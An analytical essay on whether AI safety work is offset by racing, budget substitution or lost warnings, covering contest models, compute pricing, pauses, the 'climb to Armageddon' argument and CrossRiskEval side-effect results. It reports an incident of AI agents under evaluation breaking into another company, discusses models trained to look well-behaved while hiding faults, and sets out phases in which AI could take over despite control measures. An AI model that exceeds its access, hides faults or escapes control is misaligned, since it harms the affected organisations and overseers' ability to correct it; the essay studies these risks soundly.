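Modeling Cooperation considers backfire, as in the first three rows of the lead contest, highly unlikely in practice. Backfire requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins, while partial or full offset requires much weaker assumptions. The model also omits the possibility that safety work moves the boundary by making it feasible to build systems that nobody could build before. In that case, some compensation would return even for reckless companies.

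To use the model in an estimate, an analyst would have to measure how far developers are from the boundary, as in the single-developer case, and how much a small lead is worth, which matters only when there are rivals.

### The price of compute and the safety tax

Safety also costs money. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute (the chips and computing time used to develop AI) and split it between performance and safety. If a developer spends Xₚ on performance and Xₛ on safety, it gets

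performance: p = B × Xₚ^β

safety: s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. A and B measure how productive compute is in each use, and α and β measure how fast the results grow as the developer buys more. θ describes the safety tax, which is the performance given up to make a system safe. If θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer spends more on safety. The developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, as in the ratio contest above. The winner gets 1 if nobody causes a disaster, and everybody loses d if somebody does.

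Alignment research that lets labs produce more safety with the same compute raises A. For two identical labs with α = β = θ = 1 and d = 0, the equilibrium conditions simplify to s(s − 1) = 2A. If A = 36, each lab has s = 9, and the chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If A doubled and the labs changed nothing, s would double to 18 and the chance would rise to 0.90. But the labs move compute from safety to performance, so s rises only to 12.5 and the chance to 0.86, which gives an offset ratio of about 0.46. The simplified model uses the same contest formula but gives full offset because it makes different assumptions about how labs produce safety.

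Jensen and colleagues mainly study the price of compute. When compute becomes more expensive, developers buy less of it for both purposes, so the net effect on safety could be positive or negative. They find that, among identical developers, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

Their illustration sets α = β = 0.5, so performance and safety each grow with the square root of compute, and the threshold for θ is 1. Suppose θ = 1.5 and the odds of safety are 4 to 1. If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, the odds are multiplied by 2^(0.5 − 0.75) = 0.84 and fall to about 3.4 to 1. The added performance lowers the odds more than the added safety raises them, so a tax on compute would help. If θ = 0.5, the same doubling improves the odds to about 4.8 to 1, and a tax would do harm.

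Applying this rule to real companies would require measuring θ against α/β. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, but they say researchers know far less about how safety scales than about how performance does.

### Subsidies for the more careful developer

It seems obvious that outsiders who care about safety should help the more careful developer, for instance with cheap compute. In this model, a large enough subsidy to any one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as one likes, because the others can't keep up and the subsidised developer can win easily while spending its cheap compute on safety. This result assumes a fixed prize. A developer that also values performance for its own sake will keep pushing for it even without a rival.

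Smaller subsidies are less reliable. In one illustration, the true value of A is 10. The careful developer knows this, but its rival thinks A is higher and safety therefore easier. A subsidy halves the price of compute for one of them, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising the careful developer is better. If the rival is only moderately overconfident, subsidising the rival can be better, depending on θ. When the careful developer gets the subsidy, the rival cuts corners to keep up. When the rival gets it, the careful developer doesn't cut as many corners, and the rival is under a little less pressure to cut them.

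The advice changes again if being careful means fearing a disaster more, rather than having a realistic view of how hard safety is. In one example, the careful developer's cost d is twice its rival's, and subsidizing the less careful developer is safer at every θ. With A ten times as high and B half as high, subsidizing the careful developer becomes the better choice when θ is high. Jensen and colleagues got these results by solving the model at many parameter values, not by proof. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, Jensen doubts that changing prices alone is a promising way to improve safety, and prefers discounts for developers who pass a safety audit.

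Helping a careful developer is not automatically a gain. To estimate the impact, an analyst would need to know how strongly the developer's rivals react to falling behind, and whether the danger comes from every developer or only from the one that wins the race.

### Races between states

Governments may respond to safer technology as companies do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state avoids risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If the rivals are very hostile and the gap is small, the lagging state cuts corners in the hope of gaining an advantage. In that case, catching up reduces the shared risk because the state no longer needs to cut corners.

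Stafford and colleagues also find that if rivals are not yet using the most dangerous technologies, efforts to make those technologies safer will be "attenuated or reversed by risk compensation". So the offset appears only if a state, like a company, has been holding back. An army that already fields the most dangerous system it can build will field a safer version of it.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) presents a related model of races for a dangerous military technology. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. This fits the table above, where safety work backfires only in the lead contest.

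The parameters to measure are how hostile the states are, how far apart their capabilities are, and how much a small lead is worth to them. All three are hard to quantify, and governments have reasons to hide the gap in capabilities.

### Delay when compute keeps growing

None of these models tracks time, so they can't show what happens to a lab that slows down or pauses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) returns to the period between automated software engineering and AI that beats top human experts, now called the takeoff, with three competing labs instead of one. Each lab's compute doubles every six months. Each lab uses 5% of its compute for safety research, chooses a share x for capability research, and serves customers with the rest. Progress speeds up with the square root of research compute and as the AI gets better at research. At x = 50%, the takeoff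 lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, again based on the AI Futures Project's judgment.

Compute keeps growing even if a lab slows its research, so a slower lab has more compute when it reaches each later level of capability. It therefore loses less time than one might expect. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff only from 18 to 22.1 months.

The danger in any month is

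[h + k × speed of progress] × exp(−S)

where h is the danger of having the current model in use, k is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k grow with capability. S rises by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research multiplies all later danger by exp(−1.03), or 0.36.

A month of delay lets the lab learn more before it reaches the later, more dangerous levels, but also exposes it for longer to the danger from the models it already has. Gan adds up the monthly dangers into a cumulative hazard, which is 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75%. At x = 50%, the extra knowledge from one more month lowers that sum by about 0.108 and the longer exposure adds about 0.026, so delay lowers total risk. If a takeoff at full speed lasts only 9 months, the exposure adds 0.064. If the lab learns nothing from safety research, delay only adds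 exposure, and the labs would be right to hurry.

Competing labs delay too little even when delay is worthwhile. If the three labs chose one research share together, they would accept another month whenever it cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. The takeoff would then last 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. A lab deciding alone requires a cut of 0.083, because it bears only a third of the danger it adds and a month's head start improves its odds of winning. Gan chose the value of a head start to make the labs race at 50%, so the model isn't evidence that real labs race this hard. It is more useful for studying how racing labs would respond to better safety research.

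| Safety knowledge gained per month (baseline = 1) | Research share after response | Catastrophe risk if labs stay at 50% | Catastrophe risk after response | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% | |
| 1.25 | 61% | 63% | 66% | 0.26 |
| 1.5 | 78% | 51% | 59% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 95% | 32% | 44% | 0.29 |

The labs offset between a quarter and a third of the gain by racing faster. Below the baseline, their response adds to the gain instead. If safety research is only three quarters as productive as in the baseline, a month of delay is worth so little that the labs spend 95% of their compute on capability research, and the risk is 89%. Raising productivity to the baseline would cut the risk to 81% if the labs kept spending 95%. But it also makes delay worth more to them, so they reduce capability research to 50% of their compute, and the risk falls to 75%. The net effect is nearly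 twice the gross effect, and the offset ratio is about −0.8.

Choosing between these cases requires knowing how much a month of safety research lowers later danger, and what share of the danger comes from using models rather than building stronger ones. I know of no direct way to measure either before the dangerous models exist.

### Pauses by one country or by two

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same takeoff model to a leading country and a follower six months behind. If both race at full speed, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts it to 29%, and a pause by both cuts it to 27%. The leader can pause alone for a while without being caught because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Those ideas run out as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up rather than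 six.

These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its takeoff. If the follower still completes its own takeoff, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe instead of 7%. The estimated benefit of a pause therefore depends heavily on whether the first country to finish can protect the rest of the world.

Growing compute also makes a long pause harder to police. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year of mutual pause it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, so the leader has less time to notice and respond. In Gan's calibration, a domestic rule that caps monthly risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can draw level with very capable systems.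 An estimate of such a rule's effect would need an offset term for the follower. The size of that term depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader.

### Careful labs against reckless ones

Some people who favour AI policy work argue informally against technical safety research. Without regulation, they say, safeguards are optional. When researchers show that models need another safeguard, careful labs adopt it and slow down, while reckless labs ignore it. More capable AI helps its owner build the next generation, so the gap widens and a reckless lab ends up in front.

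Safety research can raise total risk if it makes a careful developer less likely to win the race, as an invented example shows. Suppose a careful lab and a reckless lab are equally likely to build dangerous AI first, and only the winner can cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful lab wins and 30% if the reckless one does, so the total risk is 20%. New safeguards cut the careful lab's risk to 6%, which would lower the total to 18%. But if they also cut its chance of winning from 50% to 40%, the total rises to 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 30% = 20.4%. The safeguards leave total risk unchanged if they reduce the careful lab's chance of winning by about 8 percentage points.

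The example assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. If either lab can cause one whether or not it wins, total risk falls from 37% to about 34% and does not depend on who is ahead. The argument also applies only to research that leads careful labs to do more on safety. Research that lets them maintain their existing safeguards with fewer resources speeds them up. If such research raised the careful lab's chance of winning to 55%, total risk would fall to 19% even though neither lab had become safer.

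It is also unclear whether careful labs would stay careful. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) describes a game in which several players develop a risky technology and then compete with it. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but the technology less powerful. In every equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restrictions, even if they weigh winning against catastrophe differently. So a careful lab would match a reckless one instead of falling behind it. A safeguard could then have a gross effect of zero, because no lab would adopt it.

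Rivals may not speed up when a careful lab slows down. In Gan's three-lab model, when one lab cuts its research share from 50% to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if all three labs had to make the first lab's cut. After a small cut, rivals slow down if the prize for winning is large compared with what a lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is small. But the labs in the model are all equally dangerous, so these results don't address the central worry that the lead will pass to a more dangerous lab.

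The quantity to measure is how much each safeguard reduces a careful lab's chance of winning. The leading labs have had models of similar capability despite their different safety practices, which suggests that this effect has been small so far. It could grow if AI takes over more of AI research, because a delay of a few weeks would then put a lab further behind.

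## Theory: safety work that replaces other effort or hides warnings

In the models so far, developers respond to safer technology by pushing capabilities further. They may also do less safety work themselves, which raises c, the share of the work that others would have done anyway. According to an informal argument that circulated among AI safety researchers and funders in 2026, this effect is large. Its proponents add that preventing small incidents can lead companies and governments to do less about safety later.

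### How companies set their safety budgets

AI companies have commercial reasons to spend money on safety, because a model that does damage hurts the brand and invites lawsuits and regulation. The argument is that a company adds to its safety budget until another dollar would earn as much in capabilities. If outsiders then publish safety work that can replace some of the company's own, the company's next safety dollar earns less, so it moves money into capabilities until the returns match again.

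Suppose a company has $1,000 million and always puts 10% of its resources into safety. It spends $100 million on safety and $900 million on capabilities. Outsiders then give it $50 million worth of the safety work that it would have paid for. Its resources are now worth $1,050 million, so it wants $105 million of safety work. It already has $50 million of that, so it spends only $55 million and puts $945 million into capabilities. The outsiders' $50 million has added $5 million of safety work and $45 million of capabilities spending, which makes c = 0.9. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this section unless a source is named.)

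The proponents go further and put the value of commercially useful safety work at roughly zero, so c is about 1. They apply this to company employees who train models not to take harmful actions, to outsiders who do similar work, and to the people who fund them. They are particularly sceptical of outside projects that a company might finish itself within a couple of months. If a method stays useful for two years and an outside project delivers it two months before the company would have, the project is responsible for two of the 24 months, and c is about 0.92.

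### The harm from freeing company money

The proponents also claim that safety work can do harm by saving a company money. Suppose an engineer takes a safety job for $500,000 when the company would have had to pay $700,000 for someone equally good. The company saves $200,000 and will probably spend most of it on racing ahead. An outsider whose free work replaces the $700,000 hire saves the company the full amount, and if the work is public, every company that uses it saves money. The proponents think this harm is small because safety budgets are small. They also accept that the saving would be a benefit at a company that spent its money for the good of humanity.

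The harm from the freed money has to be subtracted after multiplying by (1 − c) in the net-effect formula, (1 − c) × [G × (1 − b) − X], because a company that does its own safety work doesn't free any of its own money. With G = 100, c = 0.9, b = X = 0 and 3 microdooms of this harm, the net effect is 10 − 3 = 7 microdooms. With c = 1 it is −3, while the formula without this harm would give zero.

The argument applies much less to work that reduces existential risk without helping a company commercially, such as ambitious alignment research aimed at much more powerful systems, research on how countries could verify a treaty, and policy advocacy. *When is AI safety research harmful* similarly suggests that highly theoretical research probably wouldn't happen otherwise, while empirical research has a smaller counterfactual impact. Interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, is harder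 to place. A comment on *The AI people have been right a lot* claims that companies would have done it anyway because customers don't want a black box, but adds that interpretability can still explain only a few components at a time. Companies might pay for enough of it to reassure customers but far less than safety would need.

The proponents don't conclude that people should avoid safety jobs at AI companies. Someone who only wants good scores on safety tests may cover up a problem and produce a deceptive model, while someone who cares about the outcome may fix it. In that case their work differs, so c is below 1 even if the company would have filled the job either way.

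### Do safety budgets respond this way?

Competition plausibly limits what companies spend on safety. Industry insiders told Mills (2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*) that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprints a 2026 statement on the pace of AI which says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI once promised a share of its computing power to research on aligning superintelligent systems, and critics say it denied its own team that share. But this evidence only suggests that companies spend little on safety work that isn't profitable. The substitution argument also requires that they cut their own spending when outsiders do more. To check that, we would need to compare a company's budget for a particular problem before and after outsiders made progress on it.

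Companies may also spend on safety for reasons other than profit. The blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI start-up Mechanize, expects ideology to motivate most costly safety measures. He thinks a company can afford them only if it has some market power and a lead over competitors. If he is right, a leading company with safety-minded managers could put some of the freed money back into safety, and the small added harm could become a small benefit.

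The amount of offsetting also depends on whether outside work replaces a company's own work or makes it more productive. Suppose outsiders publish a method that doubles what each safety dollar achieves. The company in the example still puts 10% of its $1,000 million into safety, so it gets twice as much safety for the same $100 million and c is zero. Outsiders can also raise the company's safety budget by discovering a new way to attack models, since the company then has to defend against it. The offsetting argument fits best when a company can use the outside product, such as a ready-made filter, directly in place of its own.

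The share c has probably risen over time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes safety research moving out of universities and into AI companies and well-funded non-profits. As companies do more of the research, they are more likely to already be working on their own version of any outside project. They also hire people who used to work on more speculative problems and put them on product safety. A funder who pays for product-like safety work may both duplicate the companies' work and use up researchers who could have done something the companies won't.

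### Incidents as a thermostat

The other half of the argument is that visible incidents make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risks, which leads to more safety effort. That effort leads to fewer incidents, and awareness and effort then fall again. Proponents compare this to a thermostat because it holds safety effort at the level that seems adequate given the incidents people see. They think the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face, made companies much more willing to pay for safety.

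Suppose a company's systems develop 100 serious faults a year. Any fault that nobody fixes causes a public incident, and each incident leads the company to fix four other faults. The company settles at 20 incidents and 80 fixes a year. If outsiders fix 10 faults a year, it settles at 18 incidents and 72 fixes. The outsiders' 10 fixes reduce the number of unfixed faults by only two, so c = 0.8. More generally, c = m/(1 + m), where m is the number of fixes that each incident prompts. Outside work therefore loses nearly all its value if companies react strongly to incidents, and keeps most of it if they barely react.

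Suppose instead that the outsiders' work hides 10 faults without fixing them, for example by training a model to look well-behaved. The public again sees 18 incidents and the company again fixes 72 faults, but 28 faults remain instead of 18. Nobody who only counts incidents can tell the two cases apart. The work has no gross effect, so an analyst would have to enter the eight extra faults, compared with no outside work, as a separate offset term.

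The thermostat responds slowly and unevenly in practice. Companies may miss early problems, so a large incident can happen without smaller ones before it, and governments may overreact or underreact. The proponents think safety effort has to keep rising as AI becomes harder to align, and they believe OpenAI's effort had fallen behind before the Hugging Face incident.

An analyst should count each effect in c only once, even if more than one argument predicts it. For example, if a company moves an engineer off a problem because outsiders have solved it, the budget argument and the thermostat argument both predict the same move.

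### Three phases of capability

The thermostat stops working once AI systems can take over the world, because inadequate safety would then show up as a takeover instead of a warning. Anyone who expects safety to be inadequate at that point may hope that large incidents happen earlier and lead to a treaty. Preventing those incidents could then be slightly harmful as well as useless. The proponents divide the future into three phases:

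1. AI systems can't take over, even if nobody has taken special measures to contain them.
2. AI systems could take over without such measures, but not with them.
3. AI systems can take over whatever the measures, so they must already be aligned or willing to accept correction. Human efforts probably no longer matter.

| Kind of work | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI control (measures that keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to) | Prevents visible incidents, so companies should ideally not use it yet | Essential |
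| Tests for misalignment | Raise awareness, but may catch problems before they become public | Mostly good |
| Alignment of current models | Reduces warnings | Reduces warnings, and may help little in phase 3 |
| Ambitious alignment research | Less likely to reduce warnings | Less likely to reduce warnings |
| Policy advocacy | Prepares governments to act on a large incident | Still useful |

In phase 2, companies would mostly catch incidents internally, so outsiders would see fewer of them. The proponents favour control research that stays secret until companies need it, and are unsure about publishing it.

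They don't know how long companies would need to put control measures in place, or when phase 1 will end, though they say it could be soon. This is a serious weakness in the advice to hold control back, because a company that waits too long risks a takeover, while one that starts too early only loses some warnings. Decker thinks AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years. That would make waiting less dangerous, but it would also mean three more years of preventable incidents. Companies that waited would also start phase 2 without the experience that comes from using control measures.

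The harm from reducing warnings is also limited, as the proponents acknowledge. If researchers do less safety work now, the resulting small incidents may prompt companies to do the work that prevents larger ones, so the large incident that was expected to lead to a treaty may never happen.

### Do incidents lead to good policy?

The case for letting warnings through depends on governments responding well to them. Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement* describes a discouraging precedent in pandemics. In 2019, a report convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels had made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them. Even after COVID,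 they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Normal Tech suspects that voters reward spending on relief but not on preparation.

The early political response to the Hugging Face incident was mixed. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a reporter's account of OpenAI head Sam Altman's visit to Congress. Altman, who had good reason to play the incident down, answered "not really" when asked whether it had come up. The White House sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for testing new models, though it is hard to know how much the incident influenced this.

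The proponents draw a different lesson from COVID. They think countries might be better prepared today if well-funded groups had campaigned for preparedness before the pandemic and had plans ready. A contact who does advocacy in Germany told them that politicians are often shocked when he explains the Hugging Face incident in detail. This is a reason to fund advocacy, which they recommend along with research on treaty verification. An incident can't lead to an enforceable treaty if nobody knows how to check compliance, and the statement that Clark reprints supports the case for verification research by saying that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of frontier AI.

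Advocacy can also be offset, because technology companies can respond by lobbying more. Proponents of advocacy reply that this would at least cost the companies money, and probably far more than the advocates spend, because the advocates have the truth on their side and the public distrusts the companies. They also expect diminishing returns to lobbying, so companies may be unable to fully cancel the advocates' gains. These are all guesses about b, and the claim about truth is especially weak because it assumes that the advocates are right about the risk.

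Incidents themselves also do harm. Suppose an incident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of growing into an existential catastrophe, which is 100 microdooms, and a good treaty would remove 10,000 microdooms. Letting the incident happen lowers existential risk only if it makes the treaty more than one percentage point more likely. This estimate leaves out the victims of any incident that humanity survives, even one that kills 1,000 people. The proponents say that their advice assumes existential risk outweighs other concerns. Safety researchers who knowingly left people unprotected would also lose some of the trust that their advocacy depends on.

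The lost treaty counts towards b in the formula, because governments would have responded to the incident. In the example, b rises above 1 if an incident raises the chance of the treaty by more than one percentage point.

### A climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, a philosophy paper subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", make a broader case against safety measures. Imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a possible death. AI safety measures, on this view, are the chalk. The argument has four premises:

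1. A safety failure will certainly happen. For AI, this means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The second premise concerns only expected damage, so it allows for luck. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments or checking aircraft, because doing so doesn't obviously make either more dangerous over time.

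The argument covers only the first failure. A climber who falls stops climbing, but AI development may continue after a disaster. Suppose a disaster would kill 12,000 people if it happened in the first year, and 20% more with each later year. A safeguard halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 50% to 25%. The table gives expected deaths over ten years, with at most one disaster a year.

| | The first disaster ends development | Development continues regardless |
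|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 14,900 | 155,800 |
| With the safeguard | 19,500 | 77,900 |

If the first disaster ends development, the safeguard causes 4,600 more deaths, which fits the argument. If development continues, it prevents 77,900. Someone unsure which case applies should reject the safeguard only if they are at least 94% sure that the first disaster would end development. If the deaths from a disaster double every year instead of growing by 20%, this threshold falls only to 92%. Measured in deaths, b is about 1.06 when the first disaster ends development and zero when development continues.

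### Replies to the climbing argument

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a version of this objection that they call holism, which covers replies that look beyond the first failure. In the example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first successful attack then hits the town instead, which is worse. They answer that we can't be sure a later AI catastrophe will happen, and that an early disaster might make later ones less likely, just as an attack on the village might lead the town to improve its security. AI that seems safe might also attract more funding and bring the catastrophe sooner.

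Their answer relies on people learning from early disasters. But when an opponent suggests that a larger first failure would teach more, they reply that people and organisations learn too slowly to keep pace with AI. They add that if safety measures make one climb worse, the same measures make every climb worse. This holds only if each climb starts from the ground, but AI systems keep their capabilities after an accident. People may well learn something from small disasters, but the argument works only if they learn a lot.

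Others might accept even a final catastrophe if AI first brought benefits such as cures for diseases. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this is a gamble, because each possible benefit has a matching harm.

Optimists reject the first premise and say safety can improve fast enough to avoid failure. If the yearly chance of disaster starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of avoiding disaster forever is about 81%. Cappelen and colleagues think such progress is unlikely for three reasons. Safety depends on fallible people, rules and devices, which limits its reliability. Safety also requires precision, while a powerful system can do damage at random. And if AI itself provides the protection, the balance between protection and danger will fluctuate, and one bad period late on could be disastrous.

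Cappelen and colleagues also point out that safety has to improve faster than the potential damage grows. If the chance of a disaster halves every year while the damage doubles, the expected damage is the same every year, so the total keeps growing. But this assumes that damage has no limit. They acknowledge in a footnote that a climber above the fatal height can't be hurt more by climbing higher, and reply that AI could do worse than kill everyone. An estimate in microdooms does limit the damage, because it counts extinction only once. Once AI systems can cause extinction, a safeguard that delays failure no longer makes the failure worse by this measure, and it leaves more time to find a lasting solution.

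Mitigation means limiting the damage when a failure happens. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as an antiviral drug against a virus made by AI, unless it encourages people to build more powerful systems. They doubt that mitigation would work against a final catastrophe, because undoing damage takes more precision than causing it and nobody can bring back the dead. Mitigation may also delay failures or make their timing more variable, which is harmful if late failures are much worse than early ones.

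They make an exception for measures that both prevent and soften a fall, such as handles fixed to the rock. The climber gets higher, but her expected injury may be smaller because she can grab the handles on the way down. *When is AI safety research harmful* makes a related distinction. If safety failures come in degrees, more research makes them milder and is therefore better. If a system is either safe or catastrophic, research that falls short of making it safe may only bring a developer into the dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe.

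## Measurements on models: side effects on other risks and on capabilities

The added risk X in the net-effect formula doesn't depend on anyone's response to the safety work. It is easier to measure than the responses in b, because researchers can test a model before and after changing it. These tests can show whether a defence against one danger makes the model worse on another or makes it more capable.

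### How CrossRiskEval works

Researchers usually test a defence only against the risk it targets. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) introduces CrossRiskEval, which gives a model nine tests before and after the defence. On every test, a higher score means more risk.

| Area | Test | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Toxicity | More toxic language in the answers |
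| Safety | Misuse | Going along with harmful requests instead of refusing |
| Safety | Exaggerated safety | Refusing harmless requests |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | Failing to tell stereotypes from their opposites |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | Agreeing with stereotyped sentences |
| Fairness | Bias query | Answering questions built on stereotypes instead of refusing |
| Privacy | Privacy agreement | Judging privacy-sensitive situations differently from people |
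| Privacy | Privacy query | Answering direct requests for private information |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | Giving out real email addresses when prompted with a person's name |

Meng and colleagues first built 18 defended models by applying six defences, two for each area, to each of three small open models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B). They then tested 14 defended models that the defences' developers had released. All the defences change the model itself, so the results don't cover filters that sit outside a model, like the one in the pathogen example.

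Each test ran five times on the original model and five times on the defended one, with the same prompts and matching random seeds. The effect size is the change in the average score divided by the original score. If the change is significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test, a rise counts as a conflict and a fall as a synergy; otherwise the result is inconclusive. For example, a privacy defence raised the misuse score of Llama-3.2-1B from 0.371 to 0.502, which is a conflict of +35%.

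Each of the 32 defended models has six tests outside the area that its defence targets, which gives 192 comparisons. Meng and colleagues excluded 26 of them from the totals, leaving 166, because the original score was 0.05 or less and moved by less than 0.05. Tiny changes to such low scores can produce enormous percentages.

### Half of the comparisons show a higher risk elsewhere

| | Comparisons | Conflict | Synergy | Inconclusive |
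|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 models defended by the researchers | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| 14 released models | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

Of the 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) show a significant effect. Half of the 166 are conflicts and about a quarter are synergies. Chance alone would make only about eight significant at the 5% level.

Whether a defence raises or reduces other risks depends on the kind of defence. Among the researchers' own 18 models, fairness defences produced 22 conflicts and 8 synergies, privacy defences 11 and 12, and safety defences 9 and 17. Safety defences in this group reduced another risk more often than they raised one, which would make X negative. The effect between two risks also depends on which one the defence targets. Fairness defences raised a privacy risk in 14 of 17 comparisons, while privacy defences raised a fairness risk in only 5 of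 15.

The largest increases were well above 100%. After Safe Unlearning, which makes a model forget harmful knowledge, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model agreed with 49% of stereotyped sentences, up from 19%. The fairness defence Task Vector raised Gemma-2-2B's misuse score from 0.19 to 0.30 and its rate of answering direct requests for private information from 2% to 26%.

Two defences with the same purpose can have opposite side effects. NPO, which trains a model away from the material it should forget, raised Llama-3.2-1B's misuse score from 0.37 to 0.50. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representation of that material, lowered the score from 0.37 to 0.34. Side effects also depend on the model. DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, raised the privacy-agreement score by 28% on Llama-3.2-1B but lowered it by 9% on Llama-3.1-8B. An analyst therefore can't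 apply X from a published test of one model to another, even if the defence is the same.

### How much the results can bear

All five runs use the same prompts and the same trained model, so passing the significance test only means that the change is larger than the randomness in the model's answers. Training the defence again or using new prompts might give a different result. Several of the released models gave the same score to three decimal places in every run, so even a very small change passes the test.

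The 83 conflicts are also not all independent. Misuse, bias query and privacy query all use the same automatic classifier to decide whether the model refused. A defence that makes a model refuse less often in general will raise all three scores and lower the score for exaggerated safety. This seems to have happened to Llama-3.2-1B after NPO, where misuse and bias query each rose by 13 points and refusals of harmless requests fell by 2. Meng and colleagues checked that the tests don't share prompts, but this doesn't rule out a shared cause.

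The classifier may be unreliable on some models. According to the published scores, the original Llama-2-7B refuses 31% of harmful requests and 80% of harmless ones. This is implausible as a description of the model's behaviour, and it is more likely that the classifier misreads text from a model that was not trained to chat. Some of the biggest conflicts come from fairness defences on Llama-2 models, so those conflicts deserve less weight.

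Any further training might disturb a model's behaviour, even if it is unrelated to a defence. To check this, Meng and colleagues trained the same original models on school mathematics problems for four of the conflicts, with matching settings and the same number of training steps.

| Model and defence | Risk that rose | After the defence | After the mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Misuse | +35% | −6% |
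| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | +36% | +10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | +20% | −13% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Task Vector | Misuse | +56% | +20% |

In the second and fourth cases, the mathematics training reproduced about a third of the increase. Attributing the full increase to the defence would overstate its effect in those cases, at least if the company would have retrained the model anyway. In the other two cases, the defence seems to be responsible for the whole increase. We can't tell from four chosen cases how the other 79 conflicts would divide between these two patterns.

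### Weak tests can miss the harm

A side effect may appear only when researchers probe a model harder. The Mistral model never answered direct requests for private information, before or after it was treated with the Safe Unlearning defence. But when Meng and colleagues tried to extract email addresses by giving the model some real names and addresses as examples, the success rate rose from 34% before the defence to 54% after it. On Llama-3.2-1B, the same defence cut the direct-request score by 31% and raised the extraction score by 13%.

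An attacker would use the stronger method, so the weaker test gives the wrong sign for the people who matter most. A published list of side effects is also probably incomplete, because researchers can find only what their tests are strong enough to reveal. An estimate that sets X to zero because a few simple tests found nothing is likely to be too optimistic.

### Reducing the side effects

Meng and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models by searching, in seven selected cases, for neurons (individual units of the network) that affect both the targeted risk and the other one. More activity in some of these neurons lowers one risk and raises the other. Resetting those neurons to their original activity in five of the defended models removed 22% to 95% of the increase in the stand-in measure of the other risk. Resetting the same number of comparable neurons chosen at random changed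 almost nothing.

This suggested a simple fix called Conflict-Aware Freezing. The developer keeps the parameters of those neurons, between 52 and 165 per model, at their original values and applies the defence training only to the other parameters. In the five cases tested, this removed 35% to 196% of the increase in the other risk, and the defence still met its original target.

| Model and defence | Risk | Original | After the defence | With freezing | Share of the increase removed |
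|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Misuse | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | Bias recognition | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196% |

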